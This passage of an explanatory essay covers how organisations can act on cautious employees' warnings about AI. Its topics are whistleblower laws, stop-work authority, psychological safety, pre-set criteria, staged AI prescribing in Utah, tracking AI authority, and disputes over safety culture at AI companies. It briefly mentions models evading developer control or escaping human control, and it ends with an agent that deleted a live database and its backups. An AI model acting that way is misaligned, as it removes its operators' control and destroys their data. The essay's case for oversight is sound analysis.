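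California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly fills this gap for companies that train the most powerful models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a breach of the law to the authorities, including a materially false statement by a large developer about catastrophic risks. Employees responsible for handling critical safety risks may also report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on their reports, and inform the board every quarter.

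In retaliation cases under the California law, an employee must first show that her warning contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees.

The protection has a high threshold. *Labor Code section 1107*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model evading its developer's control. A danger the size of the Titan accident, which killed five people, would fall far short. LawAI worries that employees will keep quiet because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk is large enough. New York's law, by contrast, can cover a serious danger to one person.

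SB 53 also leaves out contractors, who often test models for safety. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, which is very little for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong, because employees can sue for damages and boards must now hear about their concerns. There is also a rationale for covering only the staff who manage catastrophic risks, since they are probably the best informed about them, but a contractor who runs the safety tests may know as much.

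*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments decide on stricter rules. The law lets companies design their own precautions and lets officials check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to LawAI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a report reveals a danger but no breach of the law, so a warning might reach the right office without leading to any action.

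In November 2025, the European Commission launched its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets people stay anonymous while they report violations of the EU's AI Act in any EU language and answer follow-up questions. Pingen (2026) notes in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that contractors and shareholders can use it as well as employees. But legal protection against retaliation was due to begin only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Until then, users had to rely mainly on anonymity, which is hard to keep when only a few people know about a problem.

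US Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI employees nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, with no minimum of 50 victims. The bill was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it.

These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they produce more warnings. They also won't end disputes over motive. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove retaliation in such a case, which may frighten other employees whatever the truth is. A company must still be able to dismiss someone for misconduct even if that person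 has raised concerns. These laws also do little to help the engineer at the online shop, whose employer uses an AI agent but doesn't develop one.

### Authority to stop work

Some organisations give junior staff stop-work authority, which lets them stop dangerous work without first persuading a manager. In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. With stop-work authority, an objection takes effect at once instead of waiting for a manager's decision, but it isn't a veto if someone else decides when to restart.

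Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of such practices. Doctors often put a catheter into a large vein of an intensive care patient, and it can cause a deadly bloodstream infection. *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) describes a programme at Johns Hopkins Hospital. The staff received training, a cart with all the equipment, a checklist and a daily reminder to ask whether each catheter could come out. Nurses could also stop a doctor who skipped a step, unless it was an emergency. Infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in early 1998 to zero in late 2002. In a comparison unit they fell from 5.7 to 1.6, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

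Pronovost and colleagues (2006) then reported on a similar programme in 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. The result was less clear when England tried to copy the programme. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion and colleagues, 2013) found that the rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48, but no faster after staff were trained than before. English hospitals were already improving for other reasons.

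None of these studies measures the effect of nurses' authority to stop a doctor separately from the effects of the checklist and the cart. That authority probably matters, because a checklist is of little use if a nurse sees a doctor ignore it and can do nothing. But the evidence for the whole package is much stronger than the evidence for any single part.

A vague worry can justify pausing an AI agent for a day to look at its logs, because a short pause costs little, but a long delay needs much better evidence. If a delay costs a shop $10,000 a month, a one-day pause costs about $330. The pause is worth that if it lowers the probability of a $1 million failure by about 0.033 percentage points. A three-month delay would have to lower it by three percentage points.

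An engineer who is allowed to pause an AI agent briefly could turn that power into a veto by stopping the agent every morning. The company could prevent this by letting another person restart the agent and by requiring new evidence before anyone stops it again for the same reason. Managers would also have to accept a few pointless pauses without complaint, or nobody would pause the agent when it matters.

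### Psychological safety

A nurse with formal authority to stop a surgeon may not use it if she expects him to humiliate her. Amy Edmondson of Harvard studied this kind of fear in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. The concept is relevant to the earliest steps by which rhetoric affects decisions, when scornful talk leads people to expect a penalty for urging caution and they stay silent.

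Edmondson studied 51 teams at an American office-furniture manufacturer. She interviewed and observed some of the teams, then surveyed team members on questions such as whether their team held mistakes against people. Internal customers and others who dealt with a team's work also rated its behavior and performance. Teams with more psychological safety asked for feedback and discussed errors more. Teams that did so performed better, and this learning seemed to be the main way psychological safety improved performance. Members' confidence in their team's ability did not predict learning once Edmondson accounted for psychological safety.

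The outside ratings were a strength, since a contented team may overrate itself in a survey. But Edmondson's study covered one company at one time, and success may also make people feel safe. In 2017 Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was associated with more information sharing and better performance. The pooled results make it unlikely that Edmondson's finding was a fluke, but most of those studies were surveys too, so it remains uncertain whether safety improves performance or performance makes people feel safe.

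In Edmondson's earlier research on hospital units, those with better leadership reported more medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to admit errors, not more careless. Error reports can therefore be a misleading measure of safety, and a hospital director who punished the units with the most reports would probably have punished nurses for being honest about errors.

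Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The limits of psychological safety*, found that very high psychological safety was associated with worse performance on routine tasks, though less so when team members held one another accountable. An engineer who expects to be forgiven for skipping a routine task, such as reading an agent's log, may skip it. Teams therefore need to enforce agreed checks while still tolerating awkward questions.

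Managers can easily encourage questions. Doerr (2026), in *Psychological Safety*, advises leaders who introduce AI to acknowledge what they are unsure about and explain how to report problems. The advice is sensible, but nobody has shown that it changes how much authority an organisation gives to AI. Psychological safety also doesn't oblige anyone to agree with an objector, and a team has it only if colleagues who think the objector is wrong can say so just as freely.

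### Criteria written before the decision

Under pressure, people can change what counts as enough evidence. NASA's managers did this before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol's engineers found that they had to prove the shuttle wasn't ready rather than that it was. Teams can make such changes harder by writing down what evidence a decision will require before they know the results.

Chance alone can make flexible criteria misleading. Suppose that a useless system has a 5% chance of looking good on any one measure. If its supporters can choose among five independent measures after seeing the results, the chance that at least one looks good is

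1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Opponents can do the same by searching for a measure on which a good system looks bad.

Medical research offers some evidence that setting criteria early affects results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Around 2000, researchers began registering in advance which outcome would decide whether a treatment worked. Registration may plausibly explain much of the fall, although other things also changed, and ordinary care may have become harder to improve on.

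At the shop, one criterion could be the engineer's test with customers who share a name, and another could be that engineers can restore a deleted table within an hour. Her colleagues would also have to agree to keep manual approval if the agent fails. Someone who can't name any result that would satisfy her is asking for a veto. The pilots' union never named such a result in the dispute over the third crew member. The same applies to an enthusiast whose mind no failure would change.

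The team also has to decide who will run the tests and by when. If the engineer must do them in her spare time, her manager can use the criteria to ignore her. If there is no deadline, she can block the decision by never finishing them. Some dangers are hard to test for in advance, and criteria can turn out to be badly chosen, so people should be able to change the criteria. They should record the change and the reason, preferably before they see the next result.

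### Staged authority in Utah

An organisation can give an AI system some authority without giving it all of it. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that oversight loosens as the number of patients grows. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin.

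If each prescription independently has the same probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* prescriptions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate reasonably consistent with seeing no serious errors.

| Patients | What a physician does | Highest likely error rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | About 3% |
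| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | About 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The calculation assumes the physicians notice every serious error. People who approve one good answer after another tend to become less attentive, so the real limits are somewhat higher.

Moving from approval to later review is a large step, because a patient may use the wrong cream before a physician sees the mistake. Most mistakes with acne treatments are mild and easy to reverse, although some of these drugs are unsuitable during pregnancy. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can kill in one dose, since 100 cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 2%.

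Weekly samples detect common errors quickly but rare ones slowly. Suppose the system treats 400 people a week, 1% of its prescriptions are wrong, and a physician checks a sample of 20. The chance of finding a mistake in a given week is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so finding the first one would take five or six weeks on average. By then, about 22 patients would have received a wrong prescription. A larger sample would find a mistake sooner but use more of the physicians' time, which the system is supposed to save.

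The pilot is too recent to show whether staging works. Its design still has a clear advantage over arguing about whether AI can be trusted to prescribe, because sceptics can see every early decision and supporters have a route to wider authority. But reaching a set number of patients shouldn't be enough to move to the next stage. The people in charge also need to decide in advance how many errors would stop the expansion or bring back full approval.

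### Measuring use and authority separately

An organisation can widen an agent's authority without noticing if it measures only how much the agent is used. Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 changes in January, and engineers approve 900 of them beforehand. In June it makes another 1,000, but engineers approve only 300 beforehand. Use hasn't changed, but the number of changes made without prior approval has risen from 100 to 700. Measuring these changes separately from use would let managers see the agent's authority widening as it happens.

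| Use of AI | Authority of AI |
|---|---|
| Engineers who used the agent this week | Changes that nobody approved beforehand |
| Changes that the agent drafted | Agents that can delete live data |
| Hours that the agent saved | Access tokens that permit more than the job needs |

Nobody seems to have tested whether reporting both columns prevents accidents. The Chinese medical-device company's fines for employees who made too few queries are evidence that usage counts can mislead managers, and counts of authority could too. If a manager sets a target for human approvals, engineers can meet it by clicking "yes" without reading. The shop could check for this by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong change and recording whether the reviewer rejects it. Airport security software tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The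 extra logging and testing take time, so they make most sense for agents that can do serious damage.

### Disputes over safety culture at AI companies

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that at the company "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

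Leike had worked inside OpenAI, and his complaint about computing power was specific enough for the company to check. But the head of any team may think their team deserves more resources, and his statement couldn't show how the rest of the company handled danger. The statement is also old, and OpenAI has changed a great deal since.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over cybersecurity incidents. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the company "disregarded red flags". No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the case goes to trial, internal documents might show whether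 employees kept quiet or managers heard their warnings and went ahead. Confidential reporting would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

Critics have also attacked Anthropic's reputation for caution. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company began selling shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it admits could escape human control, and of weakening its safety pledges while using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November in *AISN #86*.

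The number of signatures is weak evidence about Anthropic's safety culture, because most of the best-known signatories have never worked there and they disagree about AI. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a prominent advocate of building AI faster. Both can believe Anthropic's image is misleading while disagreeing about whether the company is too reckless or too restrictive. The pun in the title is also more a label than an argument.

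The accusation about pledges is more useful, because people can compare the old text with the new. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic holds that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful competitors.

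Anthropic may be right about that, and a company should be able to correct a commitment that would do more harm than good. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. People who relied on the pledge have learned that the company may revise a written criterion when it becomes hard to keep, and they can reasonably give its next promise less weight. A commitment that the company couldn't change without an outside body's approval would be more credible, but also harder to correct if it proved mistaken.

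Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed building caution into ordinary security. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026), he argues that an advanced model resembles a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. A company should therefore limit what the model can access and make sure an authorised person can always stop it mid-task. The advice is sound, although Microsoft sells security software and stands to gain if companies follow it.

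Many banks require two employees to approve a large transfer, and nobody takes this as an accusation of theft or calls the second employee a blocker. If a company applied the same rule to every AI agent that can delete live data, a cautious engineer wouldn't have to risk her reputation by volunteering an objection each time. Her colleagues could still argue that a particular agent had earned an exception. The company would also need to limit each agent's access beforehand, because people may not be able to stop an agent in time. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.
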